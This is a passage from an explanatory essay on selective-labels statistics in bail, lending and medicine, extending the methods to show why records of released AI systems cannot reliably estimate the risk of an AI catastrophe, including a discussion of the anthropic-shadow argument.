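| Quadratic curve | 31.9% | 39.4% | 5.4 points |
| Local linear fit, which gives more weight to nearby judges | 34.6% | 43.6% | 4.2 points |

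Arnold and colleagues preferred the local linear fit because it was the most flexible and gave the smallest gap. Using it, they attributed 62% of the difference in release rates to unequal treatment of people with the same potential outcome. New arrests are only a proxy for new crimes, and they acknowledge that heavier policing of Black neighborhoods could account for some of the difference in failure rates.

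The extrapolation is fairly short, since some judges had adjusted release rates above 90%. The researchers tested it on the failure rate predicted from recorded facts, which they could calculate for every defendant, detained or not. Extending the line for released defendants gave an estimate close to the known average for all defendants, although for white defendants the known average fell just outside the margin of error. The line for actual failure rates could still curve because of unrecorded facts, which this test would not detect.

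Only a large error would overturn the main finding. If 34.6% of white defendants would fail when released, the figure for Black defendants would have to be 51.6% for the estimated unequal treatment to disappear. That 17-point difference is almost twice the largest in the table. The evidence that unequal treatment exists is therefore much stronger than the evidence for its exact size.

### Approving risky applicants in order to learn

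Comparing decision-makers can't reveal the outcomes of people they all turn down. A lender can collect this missing data by approving some applicants it would normally refuse. In Valdrighi and colleagues' counterexample, a lender refused 90% of its applicants although all of them would have repaid. It could have discovered its mistake by lending to a handful of the people it refused.

Such loans can be worth making even when the lender expects to lose money on them. Suppose it earns $20 on a loan that is repaid and loses $80 on a default, so it breaks even when 80% of borrowers repay. It has never lent to a certain kind of applicant, and thinks their repayment rate is equally likely to be 90% or 60%. It would lose an average of $5 per loan, so a lender concerned only with the next loan would refuse all these applicants and never learn which rate is right. Fifty trial loans would cost $250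 on average and would almost certainly show which it is. If the rate turned out to be 90%, the lender could then make thousands more loans at an average profit of $10 each.

Wei (2020), in *Optimal Policies for the Homogeneous Selective Labels Problem*, works out how long a lender should continue. The model is deliberately simple, with applicants whom the lender cannot tell apart. Let n be the number of outcomes seen so far, including a few imaginary ones that represent the lender's starting belief, and let p be the repayment rate they suggest. Let c be the break-even rate, and let γ, a number below 1, be the weight that the lender gives to the next decision compared with the present one. The value of being in this position is:

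V(n, p) = max{0, p − c + γ[p × V(after a repayment) + (1 − p) × V(after a default)]}

The zero is the value of refusing. The value of lending is the expected profit on the next loan, p − c, plus the value of being better informed afterward. When n is small, one more outcome can change the lender's mind, so the information may be worth more than the expected loss.

Wei proves that the best policy has a cutoff that starts below c and rises toward it as outcomes accumulate. In Wei's calculations with a break-even rate of 80%, the lender gained little from further information after about 100 outcomes. If the estimated rate falls below the cutoff, the lender stops for good. It then sees no more outcomes, so it can't learn whether the early defaults were bad luck.

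Wei shows that if a lender instead cares equally about all future decisions and maximizes average profit over an unlimited future, it should always keep some chance of approving an applicant, however bad the record looks. The cost of learning is negligible when spread over endless later loans, while a mistaken refusal would last forever.

These calculations count only the lender's losses from a default, but the experiment can also harm borrowers. If the true repayment rate in the example is 60%, about 20 of the 50 trial borrowers will default. Wei notes that a default can damage a borrower's creditworthiness, and suggests that c could include the borrower's gains and losses, although they are harder to measure. Even then, the borrowers who default are harmed, while the lender and later applicants get most of the benefit. The lender could tell trial borrowers about the risk, offer smaller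 loans or forgive some of the debt.

A court has fewer ways to limit the harm. If it released high-risk defendants to learn how they behave, any crimes they committed would hurt people who had not agreed to take part. Wei's lender can also accept early losses because each one is limited and later profits can make up for it. Someone deciding whether to release an AI model that might cause a catastrophe can't count on the loss being limited or recoverable.

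## Estimates and bounds for outcomes that no decision revealed

Comparing lenient judges with strict ones requires several decision-makers who receive similar cases. Many records come from a single decision-maker, or from several whose cases differ in unknown ways. Analysts can still estimate the hidden outcomes if they assume that the records contain everything relevant. Without that assumption, they can calculate how low and how high the answer could be.

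### Estimates that treat the file as complete

Suppose a judge hears 200 cases whose files differ only in the length of the defendant's criminal record, which is short for 100 defendants and long for the other 100. She releases 80 people with short records, 8 of whom miss court, and 40 people with long records, 16 of whom miss court. Of the 120 people released, 20% miss court. The rate would probably be higher if she released all 200, because most of the people she detained have long records.

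Outcome modelling corrects for this by predicting a result for everyone. If 10% of the 100 people with short records and 40% of the 100 people with long records would miss court, releasing everyone would lead to 10 + 40 = 50 missed court dates, a rate of 25%.

Inverse-probability weighting gives the same figure by counting each released person as more than one person, to represent similar people in jail. People with short records had an 80% chance of release, so each one released counts as 1/0.8 = 1.25 people. People with long records had a 40% chance, so each one released counts as 1/0.4 = 2.5. The weighted number of failures is 8 × 1.25 + 16 × 2.5 = 50, which is again 25%.

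Let m(X) be the predicted failure rate for someone with file X, and e(X) the chance that the judge releases such a person. The two methods, and a third that combines them, are averages over all 200 defendants:

outcome modelling: average of m(X)

weighting: average of (1 − D) × Y / e(X)

doubly robust: average of [m(X) + (1 − D) × (Y − m(X)) / e(X)]

Real files contain hundreds of facts, so an analyst has to estimate both m and e and may get either wrong. The doubly robust method starts from the predictions and corrects them using the weighted errors among released people, which gives the right answer if either the predictions or the weights are right. Suppose the analyst ignores criminal records and predicts 20% for everyone. That implies 16 failures among the released people with short records, where only 8 occurred, and 8 among those with long records, where 16 occurred. The weighted errors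 add up to −8 × 1.25 + 8 × 2.5 = 10 extra failures in 200 cases, or 5 percentage points. Adding these to the 20% gives the right answer, 25%. If instead the predictions are right and the weights are wrong, the errors within each type of record cancel out and the estimate stays at 25%.

Coston, Mishler and colleagues (2019), in *Counterfactual Risk Assessments, Evaluation, and Fairness*, recommend it for this reason. They note that all three methods require overlap, no unmeasured confounders and no effect of one decision on another case's outcome. Analysts can't tell from the records whether an unmeasured confounder exists. A small chance of release satisfies overlap but can still cause problems in practice, because weighting counts a released person who had a 1% chance as 100 people.

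All three formulas give wrong estimates when there is an unmeasured confounder. For the 100 defendants with identical files described earlier, each formula gives a failure rate of 10%, but the true rate is 22%.

### How recorded outcomes can favor the wrong model

Coston and colleagues studied the same child-maltreatment hotline as De-Arteaga and colleagues, but their outcome was whether the hotline received another referral within six months. The county can record this for every call. But an investigation may prevent a second referral, and a worker deciding whether to investigate needs to know what would happen without an investigation. That outcome, Y(0), is hidden for every call that workers investigated.

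The researchers trained one model on all of the calls and another on only the calls that workers had not investigated. They compared the models using data from more than 30,000 calls. The first model looked better when they checked predictions against the recorded outcomes of all calls, but the two looked equally good when they checked only uninvestigated calls. When they used doubly robust estimates of Y(0) for all calls, the second model was better, and the first underestimated the risk to children whose cases had benefited from an investigation.

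Coston and colleagues tested the comparisons on 100,000 simulated cases for which they knew both potential outcomes. The simulated intervention cut each person's risk by 90% and went more often to people at high risk. As a result, 17% of cases had a recorded bad outcome, but 40% would have had one without the intervention. Checking against recorded outcomes again favored the worse model, and the doubly robust comparison came closest to the truth. But the simulation was designed to meet the method's assumptions, and the hotline data may not meet them.

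For the real calls, the researchers looked at which children social workers later placed outside the home. If each model had flagged the half of calls it rated riskier, the model trained on all calls would have missed nearly half of the children later placed, and the second model would have missed 27%. This independently supports the second model, provided that social workers are good judges of risk.

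The choice of outcome can also make a fair model look unfair. Coston and colleagues imagine a school that offers tutoring during girls' sports practice, so only boys attend, and everyone who gets tutoring passes. A model that perfectly predicts who would fail without a tutor will seem to raise more false alarms about boys, because the boys it flags are tutored and pass. Similarly, in the hotline data, workers were more likely to investigate cases involving Black families, and investigations reduced the risk. The second model therefore appeared less accurate for some racial groups than for others when judged by recorded outcomes, but most of that difference disappeared in the doubly robust comparison.

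### Setting every hidden outcome to 0, then to 1

An analyst who suspects that the judge knew more than the file contains can drop the assumption that the file is complete. The simplest way to do so, which Rambachan, Coston and Kennedy (2022), in *Robust Design and Evaluation of Predictive Algorithms under Unobserved Confounding*, trace to the economist Charles Manski, is to suppose first that nobody in jail would have missed court, and then that everybody would have:

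lowest failure rate = Pr(Y = 1 and D = 0)

highest failure rate = Pr(Y = 1 and D = 0) + Pr(D = 1)

For the 200 defendants, the 24 recorded failures give a lower bound of 12% on the failure rate. Counting all 80 detained people as failures too gives an upper bound of 52%. For the 100 defendants with identical files, the bounds are 6% and 46%, and the true rate of 22% lies between them.

These bounds can't be wrong if the records are accurate, but they may be too wide to answer the question. In the earlier example, the judge released all 1,000 people in group A and 500 of the 1,000 in group B. Group A's failure rate is 30%, while group B's could be from 10% to 60%, so the court's records can't show which group is riskier. They also can't show whether the judge met the equal-opportunity standard. Of the people in group B who would have appeared, she released 44% if all 500 detainees would have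 appeared and 100% if none would have. She released 100% of such people in group A, so the gap could be from zero to 56 percentage points.

### Limiting how different the hidden cases can be

Between assuming that the file is complete and assuming nothing, an analyst can set a limit on how much the judge's extra information mattered. Let δ(x) be the failure rate that detained people with file x would have had if released, minus the rate among released people with the same file. The true rate for everyone with that file is then:

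Pr(Y(0) = 1 | X = x) = m(x) + (1 − e(x)) × δ(x)

Setting δ to zero gives the estimate from outcome modelling, and letting δ take any possible value gives the worst-case bounds. Rambachan and colleagues show how to calculate bounds for any range of δ the analyst considers credible. The analyst might assume, for example, that detained people would have failed at no more than some multiple of the rate for released people with the same file.

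| Assumption about detained people in the 200 cases | Lowest overall failure rate | Highest overall failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| They would fail as often as released people with the same file | 25% | 25% |
| They would fail between one and two times as often | 25% | 38% |
| None | 12% | 52% |

The second row is much more informative than the third, but it depends on the limit of two being right. Among the 100 defendants with identical files, 10% of the released people failed, and 40% of the detained people would have, which is four times the rate. With a limit of two, an analyst would report a range of 10% to 14%, but the true overall rate is 22%.

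Other data can sometimes supply the limit. A bank may know, for example, whether refused applicants defaulted on a credit card. Suppose card and loan outcomes match for 85% of approved borrowers, the bank assumes the same match rate for refused applicants, and 5% of refused applicants defaulted on their cards. Card and loan outcomes would then differ for 15% of refused applicants. If every card defaulter would also have defaulted on the loan, that 15% would have defaulted only on the loan, and the loan default rate would be 20%. If no card defaulter would have defaulted on the loan, card defaulters make up 5 points of the 15, and the other 10 points are people who would have defaulted only on the loan, so the loan default rate would be 10%. The card data narrow the range from 0–100% to 10–20%, but the bank can't check whether the outcomes match as often for the people it refused.

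Random assignment of judges can also narrow the bounds, without the extra assumptions that an exact estimate needs. Each judge's records give worst-case bounds on the same failure rate, so the true rate must lie within all of them. The earlier lenient judge's records give 18% to 28%. The strict judge's records give 12% to 42%, which contains the first range and so doesn't narrow it, although another judge's records might.

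An analyst can also calculate how large δ would have to be to change a conclusion. If the county in the example would tolerate a 30% failure rate, releasing everyone would exceed that limit once detained people were about 1.4 times as likely to fail as similar people whom the judge released. Rambachan and colleagues call such a threshold a "breakdown" level. They studied personal loans at a large Australian bank, where a credit score appeared more accurate for applicants with higher incomes if they ignored unmeasured confounders. They then calculated how much confounding would make that difference vanish. People who know how the bank lends would have to judge whether that much confounding is plausible, because the data can't be used to determine this.

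### The Dane County trial

The trial in Dane County used randomization to avoid some of these assumptions. It ran from mid-2017 to the end of 2019, and the judge saw Public Safety Assessment scores in half of the hearings. The assessment scores the risk of missing court and the risk of a new crime from 1 to 6, with a separate flag for violent crime. A second formula turns the scores into a recommendation for release on a signature or for cash bail. Ben-Michael and colleagues analysed 1,891 first-arrest cases, about 40% of those enrolled.

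The study examined whether the scores helped the judge make fewer mistakes. If the outcome is a new crime, for example, a release followed by one is a false negative, and cash bail for someone who would have committed no crime if released is a false positive. The records show false negatives but not false positives, which depend on Y(0), the outcome if released, for people who faced cash bail.

The comparison works because the two halves of the trial are random samples of the same defendants. In an invented example, each half has 100 people. Without the scores, the judge releases 75, of whom 60 stay out of trouble and 15 don't. With the scores, she releases 72, of whom 59 stay out of trouble and 13 don't. Let S be the number in each hundred who would stay out of trouble if released. Nobody knows S, but apart from chance it is the same in both halves. The number of false positives is S − 60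 without the scores and S − 59 with them, so the scores add one, whatever S is. They also prevent two false negatives, so the judge makes one fewer mistake overall. But the number of false positives without the scores could be anything from 0 to 25, so neither error rate is identified.

In general:

change in false positives = −(change in the share of people released who stay out of trouble)

Unlike the estimates at the start of this section, this result holds even if the judge knew things that aren't in the file. But it requires that the scores affect a defendant's behavior only through the bail decision, and that one hearing doesn't influence another. The researchers used only first arrests partly to make the second requirement more credible. Griffin, Danser and colleagues (2024) mention in *Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF* that prosecutors and defense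 lawyers saw the scores too. A lawyer who saw a high score might have pressed a client harder to come to court, which would violate the first requirement.

The scores changed some decisions. The judge's decision matched the recommendation in about 70% of hearings when the judge hadn't seen it and in about 76% when the judge had. But Ben-Michael and colleagues found no statistically significant change in false negatives, false positives or total mistakes, whether they counted missed court dates, new crimes or new violent crimes.

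The summary of the trial's final report, by Griffin and colleagues, describes a similar result. Among people with a score of 5 for new crime, the share released on a signature fell from 58% to 45% when the scores were available. Yet 28% of all defendants in hearings with the scores were involved in new criminal activity, compared with 27% in hearings without them, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The scores also did not measurably change missed court dates, days in jail or racial fairness.

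Griffin and colleagues suggest that the likely reasons are that the scores did not separate high-risk from low-risk people well in Dane County and that bail itself had little effect. They estimate that only about 5% of defendants would misbehave after release on a signature but not under cash bail. If so, what people did under cash bail would be a good guide to Y(0), and the hidden outcomes would be less uncertain than worst-case bounds suggest. But estimating how many people have different values of Y(0) and Y(1) requires stronger assumptions than comparing error rates does, because nobody observes both values for the same person.

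### Comparing the judge with the score alone

A county might also consider following the recommendation automatically. No hearings in the trial were decided that way, but the researchers knew what the formula recommended in every case.

| Number of hearings | Judge without scores | Judge with scores |
|---|---|---|
| Judge releases, score recommends release | 510 | 543 |
| Judge releases, score recommends cash bail | 195 | 162 |
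| Judge requires cash bail, score recommends release | 89 | 70 |
| Judge requires cash bail, score recommends cash bail | 149 | 173 |

When the judge and the score agree, they are both right or both wrong. As with the small-loans company's software, the only problem is the people in the third row, whom the score would have released but the judge did not. This row contains 89 of the 943 hearings held without the scores, or 9.4%.

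Let a false negative cost 1 and a false positive cost l. If a person in the third row would have committed a crime, the score would have made a mistake that costs 1 and the judge was right. If the person would not have, the judge made a mistake that costs l and the score would have been right. The difference in cost between the score and the judge therefore ranges from −l to +1 for each such person. D’Amour gives the resulting distance between the bounds when an analyst uses only one half of the trial:

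width = (1 + l) × P(judge withholds, algorithm releases)

If both mistakes cost the same, l = 1 and the width is 2 × 9.4 = 18.8 percentage points.

Using both halves of the trial narrows the bounds. Suppose that following the score would mean releasing 60 of every 100 people. Without the scores, the judge releases 50 of those 60, of whom 41 stay out of trouble and 9 don't, so 10 outcomes are unknown. With the scores, she releases 52, of whom 40 stay out of trouble and 12 don't, so 8 are unknown. Because the two groups of 60 differ only by chance, the results can be combined. If all 60 were released, at least 41 would stay out of trouble and at least 12 would not, which leaves only 7 unknown. The trial can't narrow the bounds further, because the judge decides each case either with the score or without it, never both ways.

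In the half of the Dane County hearings with scores, only 70 of 948 (7.4%) were ambiguous. The combined bounds are therefore at most about 15 points wide, even for a comparison with the judge who hadn't seen the scores. D'Amour notes that they are also tighter than bounds that use only the most lenient decision-maker, as contraction does.

Bounds this wide can still settle a question. In the worst case for the judge, all 89 people in the third row would have stayed out of trouble. Even then, following the score automatically would have produced more false positives if more than 89 of the 195 people she released against its recommendation stayed out of trouble. Ben-Michael and colleagues found significantly more false positives for the score alone, and no clear difference in false negatives. For new crimes overall, the judge was the better choice if a false positive was at least 1.78 times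 as bad as a false negative. The threshold was 1.63 for missed court dates and 0.35 for violent crimes. Below these thresholds, the result was unclear. The score alone was not clearly better at any ratio between 0.01 and 100.

Researchers can use the same records to test any other system that can make recommendations from the files, without running a new trial. Llama 3, an open language model from 2024, was also harsher than the judge when tested this way. That model is far behind current ones, so its result is weak evidence of what a newer system would recommend.

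### Improvements that hold for every possible outcome

An analyst can sometimes show that a rule needs replacing even when the hidden outcomes remain unknown. Suppose a lender's software refuses a certain type of applicant, and two groups each contain 100 such people. In the past, loan officers approved 90 in each group, and 85 repaid. Approving everyone of this type would lead to at most 15 mistakes per group, even if the other 10 would all have defaulted, while refusing them leads to at least 85. The change also raises approvals equally in both groups, so it doesn't widen the gap between them.

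*Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* generalizes this reasoning. It defines a frontier of algorithms for which improving accuracy for one group, accuracy for the other group, or fairness would worsen at least one of the other two. Hidden outcomes make both the frontier and the existing algorithm's position uncertain. The calculation has to use the same assumed outcomes for both. Otherwise, an algorithm could seem inefficient merely because the frontier was calculated from different assumed outcomes.

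The paper derives a test for the case where accuracy means few wrong decisions and fairness means demographic parity. The test checks whether the existing algorithm could be on the frontier under any possible set of hidden outcomes. If it couldn't, the paper constructs a single replacement that is more accurate for both groups and no less fair, whatever the hidden outcomes are. This could matter in court, because US employment law can prohibit a selection procedure if a less discriminatory alternative would serve the employer's legitimate interests. The October 2026 draft doesn't yet apply the test to real data, so it is unclear how often algorithms in use would fail it.

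An auditor who assumes the file is complete can search more widely. *Characterizing Fairness Over the Set of Good Models Under Selective Labels* (Coston, Rambachan and Chouldechova, 2021) gives a method for finding the smallest gap between groups among all models that predict about as well as an existing one. On credit data with missing outcomes, the method produced a model with a smaller gap than the original. If the file omits a confounder, that improvement could be illusory, which is not true of a replacement that works for every possible set of outcomes.

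### Clinicians' guesses as labels

In some medical records most of the relevant outcomes are missing, so worst-case bounds are almost useless. After a cardiac arrest, doctors and families may withdraw life support from a patient in a coma because they expect no recovery. The patient then dies, and nobody learns whether the expectation was right. If researchers record these deaths as failures to recover, a model trained on the records will largely learn to predict when doctors withdraw life support. Doctors who rely on its predictions may then withdraw treatment from similar patients, whose deaths will seem to confirm the predictions.

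Shen, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Under Treatment-Induced Label Indeterminacy with Expert Annotations of Counterfactual Outcomes*, studied 2,497 patients. The outcome under continued treatment was unknown for 1,429 of them (57%) because of a decision to limit treatment or another fatal event, such as organ failure. Worst-case bounds on the recovery rate would therefore be 57 percentage points apart.

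Instead, the researchers used guesses from an earlier clinical study. Three to five experts had reviewed a summary of each of these patients and estimated the chance that the patient would have regained consciousness and left the hospital alive if treatment had continued. They chose from seven answers, each with a range of probabilities, from no chance of recovery to more likely than not. Shen and colleagues used the guesses as substitute labels in training and testing, but stress that they are not ground truth. Experts who disagree about one of these patients may all be making reasonable judgments about something that nobody can find out, whereas when people label a photograph differently, at least one of them is wrong.

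The researchers scored models separately on the patients with known outcomes and on the rest. Some models ranked the patients with known outcomes about equally well but gave quite different probabilities for the others. A hospital that tested only on known outcomes would have had no reason to prefer one of these models to another, although the choice could affect decisions about life support. Training a model to agree more closely with the experts generally made it less accurate for patients with known outcomes. The experts may have been wrong, or the two kinds of patient may differ in ways the model couldn't represent, and the data can't show which explanation is right.

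The experts may also share the pessimism of the doctors who withdrew treatment. If so, more reviewers would repeat the same error. A hospital could test the experts by asking them to predict recovery for patients who continued treatment, without telling them the outcomes, and then comparing the predictions with what happened. This would show how well they predict recovery for those patients, but not for patients whose treatment stopped, who may have looked worse at the bedside in ways that a written summary leaves out. Experts who estimate the probability of an AI catastrophe may similarly share a bias.

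## What happens to these methods when no comparable case exists

The methods described so far estimate unobserved outcomes from observed ones. Whether this can work for an AI catastrophe depends on why the outcome is unobserved. The reason differs between AI systems that developers have released, those they have withheld and those they have not yet built.

### Released, withheld and unbuilt systems

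When a developer has released a system (D = 0), its outcome can be observed. The label "no catastrophe" is a real observation, though a provisional one, since the harm could still appear. *Humanity in the Age of AI* (El Louadi, 2025) criticizes two 2025 publications that expected superintelligent AI to destroy humanity or make it obsolete within a decade, and counts the lack of any such event from 2023 to 2025 against them. That record is some evidence that the systems of those years were not catastrophically dangerous as people used them. The predictions concerned much more capable systems, so the record is relevant to them only if the more capable systems turn out to resemble the earlier ones.

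When a developer withholds a system, that decision hides the outcome label. Anthropic held back Claude Mythos Preview but still published a 244-page model card describing what the model could do. *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries* reports that this was the company's first card for a model it wasn't selling. The model's capabilities, X, are therefore recorded, and only Y(0), the outcome if it had been released, is missing. The unreleased models that worried Mills's sources are in the same position, although outsiders may know much less about X.

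Withheld systems present a selective-labels problem, but systems that nobody has built do not. Releasing Mythos Preview in April would have revealed its Y(0). An unbuilt system has no file, no decision and no outcome, and no decision available today would reveal its Y(0).

### Running each method on an unbuilt system

Suppose, generously, that someone could write a future system's file, x*, in advance. In an invented example, five developers have released 100 systems, none of which has caused a catastrophe, and x* describes abilities that none of the 100 had. The quantity of interest is Pr(Y(0) = 1 | X = x*), the chance that releasing such a system would lead to catastrophe.

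| Method | What it needs | Result for x* |
|---|---|---|
| Contraction | A decision-maker who has released such cases | The highest release rate is 0%, so there are no cases to rank |
| Judges as an instrumental variable | Decision-makers with different release rates for such cases | 0/0, because every developer's rate is zero |
| Inverse-probability weighting | A chance of release, e(x*), above zero | 0/0 |
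| Doubly robust estimate | Overlap, and either good predictions or good weights | Only the prediction m(x*), with no observed errors to correct it |
| Worst-case bounds | Accurate records | 0 to 1 |

The last row is correct but useless. Valdrighi and colleagues note that the interval from 0 to 1 is valid for any applicant because it requires no knowledge. D'Amour's formula for comparing two policies also gives the widest possible bounds if every case is like x*, because current practice then withholds everything that the proposed policy would release.

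A division by zero is at least a visible error. Running the methods on the 100 released systems and applying the answer to x* is more dangerous, because several of the methods then produce an estimate of zero that looks valid. Contraction starts with no failures and still has none after removing the systems that a risk score ranks highest, so an excellent score and a random one tie. If an analyst plots each developer's failure rate against its release rate, the line is flat and predicts 0% failures at full release. Limiting the hidden cases' risk to a multiple of the released systems' risk doesn't help, because any multiple of zero is zero. If the analyst instead assumes a risk at most five percentage points above that of the released systems, the bounds are 0% and 5%, and the upper bound comes entirely from the assumption.

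These methods work somewhat better for withheld systems. If one developer withholds a model and a bolder rival releases a similar one, the results of that release can help estimate what the withheld model would have done, just as lenient judges' releases help estimate what defendants jailed by stricter judges would have done. But comparing developers is not a natural experiment, because each developer decides only about the models it built, whereas New York's courts assigned defendants to judges by rotation. A bolder developer may also build different models or attach better safeguards.

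### What a record of zeros leaves open

Courts know that a long criminal record predicts missed court dates because some released defendants with long records missed court. Nobody can learn what predicts a failure in this way from data that contain no failures.

Suppose 50 of the 100 released systems could act on the internet without supervision and 50 could not. One analyst believes that each unsupervised system had a 1-in-1,000 chance of causing a catastrophe and the others had none. Another believes the reverse. The chance of seeing no catastrophe is 0.999^50, or about 95%, under either theory, so the record gives no reason to prefer either, although one analyst would restrict unsupervised systems and the other would encourage them. Thousands more uneventful releases, evenly divided between the two types, would weaken both theories equally.

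The usual ways of scoring a risk model fail too. The AUC, which Schubert and colleagues used for their heart models, is undefined when no case had the outcome. If every label is zero, a model trained to match the labels will push its predicted risk toward zero for every system in the data, whatever it assumes about systems outside the data. The zeros can still put an upper bound on the overall risk for the systems that produced them, which is the subject of "Estimating the chance of something that testing has never shown".

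### Estimates far from the data

An analyst can get more variation by choosing a lesser harm that does occur and projecting its trend to more capable systems. The political scientists King and Zeng explain the problem with such projections in *The Dangers of Extreme Counterfactuals*. If one more year of education raises annual income by $1,000 in a linear model, 50 more years would raise it by $50,000. The software calculates both figures the same way and doesn't warn the user that the second is silly.

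In an invented AI example, systems with ability scores from 9 to 11 cause about as many minor incidents per year as their score. Two formulas fit:

g₁(s) = s

g₂(s) = 5 + s²/20

Two formulas that predict incidents from a system's score can differ by no more than 0.05 incidents within the range of the data, too little for any realistic dataset to distinguish them. For a system with a score of 40, which is outside that range, the first formula predicts 40 incidents and the second predicts 85. A margin of error calculated from either formula would be misleading, because it assumes that the formula is right.

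King and Zeng prove a general version of this. Let X* be a point at the center of the data where two models give about the same prediction, and let L₁ and L₂ be the steepest slopes the models can have between there and the case of interest. Then:

|g₁(x) − g₂(x)| ≤ (L₁ + L₂) × |x − X*|

The largest possible disagreement between two models grows in proportion to the distance from the data. In the example, the slopes are at most 1 and 4 and the distance is 30, so the models could differ by up to 150 incidents. They actually differ by 45. The theorem sets only an upper limit, so two models may still agree far from the data. But choosing the model that fits better won't help, because the available data can't show which one is right that far away.

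King and Zeng's practical test is to check whether a case lies inside the "convex hull" of the data, the smallest shape without dents that contains every observed case. With one variable, this is the range from the lowest value to the highest. They applied the test to data on countries, of the kind scholars routinely use to study the effects of democracy. A hypothetical autocratic Poland in 1990 lies inside the hull, since the world has had autocracies that otherwise resembled Poland, but a hypothetical autocratic Canada in 1996 lies outside. When they imagined turning every full democracy into an autocracy and every autocracy into a full democracy, 71.6% of the 5,814 cases fell outside.

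A system more capable than any yet released fails this test by definition. A system that passes could still be dangerous in a way nobody recorded, because the hull covers only the variables the analyst chose.

*Empirical versus Theoretical Claims about Extreme Counterfactuals*, King and Zeng's reply to critics, defends their test for the usual situation, in which researchers aren't certain of the correct formula. Sometimes theory supplies one. Astronomers can estimate the chance that a passing star will disrupt the solar system without having seen it happen, because they know how many stars are nearby and how gravity works. AI has no comparable theory. Jackson and colleagues observe that nuclear and aerospace engineers can specify and bound the ways their systems fail, but that this isn't true of frontier AI, which is general-purpose and works in open-ended settings. The section "Building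 a risk estimate from the steps of a scenario" covers dangers that a list of specified failures would leave out.

This helps explain why published odds of doom vary so widely. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) reports that the safety researcher Roman Yampolskiy put the chance at 99.99%, while Yann LeCun, founder of AMI Labs, considers it much less likely than a nuclear holocaust. Some of the gap comes from differing definitions, since "doom" can mean human extinction, the collapse of civilization or the loss of human control over society. But two people who agreed on a definition and on every fact about existing systems could still give very different estimates, as the two formulas do at a score of 40.

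### A single world and irreversible outcomes

Even a perfect file on the unbuilt system would leave a problem that courts don't have. The Dane County trial could compare its two halves because each defendant's outcome was largely separate from the others', but a catastrophe affects everyone at once. Suppose a developer gave a new system to a random half of its users and someone in that half used it to start a pandemic. The other half would fall ill too, so the trial would find little or no difference between the groups. D'Amour's condition that the decision in one case doesn't affect the outcome in another would fail for the outcome the trial was meant to measure.

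The developer can't randomize across whole worlds because there is only one. A 30% failure rate among defendants is a share of people, and a court could count it by releasing them all. In a single world, a catastrophe either happens or doesn't, so there is no such share to count. A decade without a catastrophe would do little to distinguish a 1% risk from a 20% risk, because that outcome would be likely under either.

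A decision-maker must also survive its mistakes to learn from them. Wei's lender is still in business after a default and can use what it learned in later decisions. If a bad outcome would leave no later decisions to improve, a developer can learn only from releases that go well. Those releases may reassure the developer for a long time even if each one carries an unacceptable risk.

The argument from irreversibility is strongest for human extinction or a permanent loss of control. It is weaker for a cyberattack that met California's threshold of $1 billion in property damage, because investigators could study the attack and developers could change their systems afterward.

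### The anthropic shadow

Extinction would leave no one to record it. In *Anthropic Shadow*, Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom (2010) argue that this makes history look safer than it was. They study existential risks, which could end intelligent life from Earth or permanently and drastically reduce its potential.

Let P be the chance that a catastrophe, such as a supervolcanic eruption, happens in a given period, and let Q be the chance that humanity survives it. Among histories that still contain people, the chance that the period included an eruption is:

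Pr(eruption | people survive) = PQ / (1 − P + PQ)

With P = 0.5 and Q = 0.1, this is 0.05/0.55, or 1 in 11. Survivors who estimated the danger from their own past would tend to find about 9%, when the true chance was 50%, or 5.5 times as high. This ratio grows without limit as Q approaches zero. The paper concludes that people should have "no confidence" in estimates from history for events that would certainly kill everyone. Ćirković had published a version of the model in *Evolutionary Catastrophes and the Goldilocks Problem* (2007).

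Physicists once worried that a particle collider might trigger an event that destroyed the planet. A standard reassurance was that cosmic rays have caused more energetic collisions for 4.5 billion years and the Earth is still here. Ćirković and colleagues reply that nobody would be here to observe any other outcome. They prefer the approach in Tegmark and Bostrom's *How unlikely is a doomsday catastrophe?*, which uses the ages of planets and Earth's relatively late formation to bound the risk without relying on Earth's survival. For vacuum collapse, one of the feared events, this gives a rate below one per billion years.

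The main critic is the philosopher Teruji Thomas. In *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow* (2024), he accepts the formula but rejects the conclusion, because survival is itself evidence that catastrophes are rare. Suppose people look back over 11 periods and find one eruption, which they survived. They know that Q is 0.1 and want to compare P = 1/2 with P = 1/11.

| | If P = 1/2 | If P = 1/11 |
|---|---|---|
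| Chance that people survive all 11 periods | 0.14% | 39% |
| Chance of exactly one eruption, given that they survive | 39% | 9.9% |
| Chance of both | 0.054% | 3.9% |

The second row shows the effect that worried Ćirković and colleagues. Given survival, one eruption in 11 periods fits the higher rate about four times better. But survival was about 280 times more likely at the lower rate, so the full evidence favors the lower rate, 1/11, by about 72 to 1. The ratio is the same for a coin that lands heads once in 11 tosses that don't affect survival, because the chance of surviving k eruptions is Q^k whatever P is and so cancels out of the comparison.

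Supporters of the anthropic shadow sometimes compare humanity to someone whose fishing net has six-inch holes and who therefore learns nothing about small fish. Thomas replies that what the person can learn depends on why the holes are that large. If the net was designed to catch every fish in the pond, its large holes are evidence that there are no small fish. Thomas argues that humanity's survival is likewise evidence about how dangerous its past was. An observer on Mars who read Earth's history would draw that inference, and people on Earth have essentially the same evidence.

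The dispute is over whether people may treat their own existence as evidence. *against anthropic shadow*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, tests this with two guns, one that fires 999 times in 1,000 and one that fires once in 1,000. A player picks one at random, pulls the trigger and survives. Players who keep the same gun for a second round survive both rounds about half the time, while those who switch survive both about once in 1,000, so surviving the first round is evidence about which gun the player picked. The post finds one way to defend the anthropic shadow, by supposing that there are many inhabited planets and that people should reason as random members of a group containing only observers at the same point in their planet's history. It treats that choice of group as arbitrary, though one commenter still maintained that people can't learn from a fact they could never have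 found to be false.

The critics seem to be right, but the anthropic shadow would matter little for AI anyway. It can only hide events that remove the observers, so it can't explain why no AI-enabled attack has killed thousands. Ćirković and colleagues concentrate on natural hazards and say that we can generally learn little about man-made ones from deep history. By Thomas's reasoning, humans' survival for 200,000 years is strong evidence that natural extinction risks are low. Hardly any of those years included a capable AI system, so on either view they provide almost no information about AI.

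### Where selective labels do occur inside AI services

The fairness methods are more likely to work for the everyday decisions of companies that run AI systems. A company never learns what a user would have done with an answer its model refused to give, or what the owner of a banned account would have done next. But it makes many such decisions, and it answers some requests and leaves some accounts open, just as a court releases some defendants.

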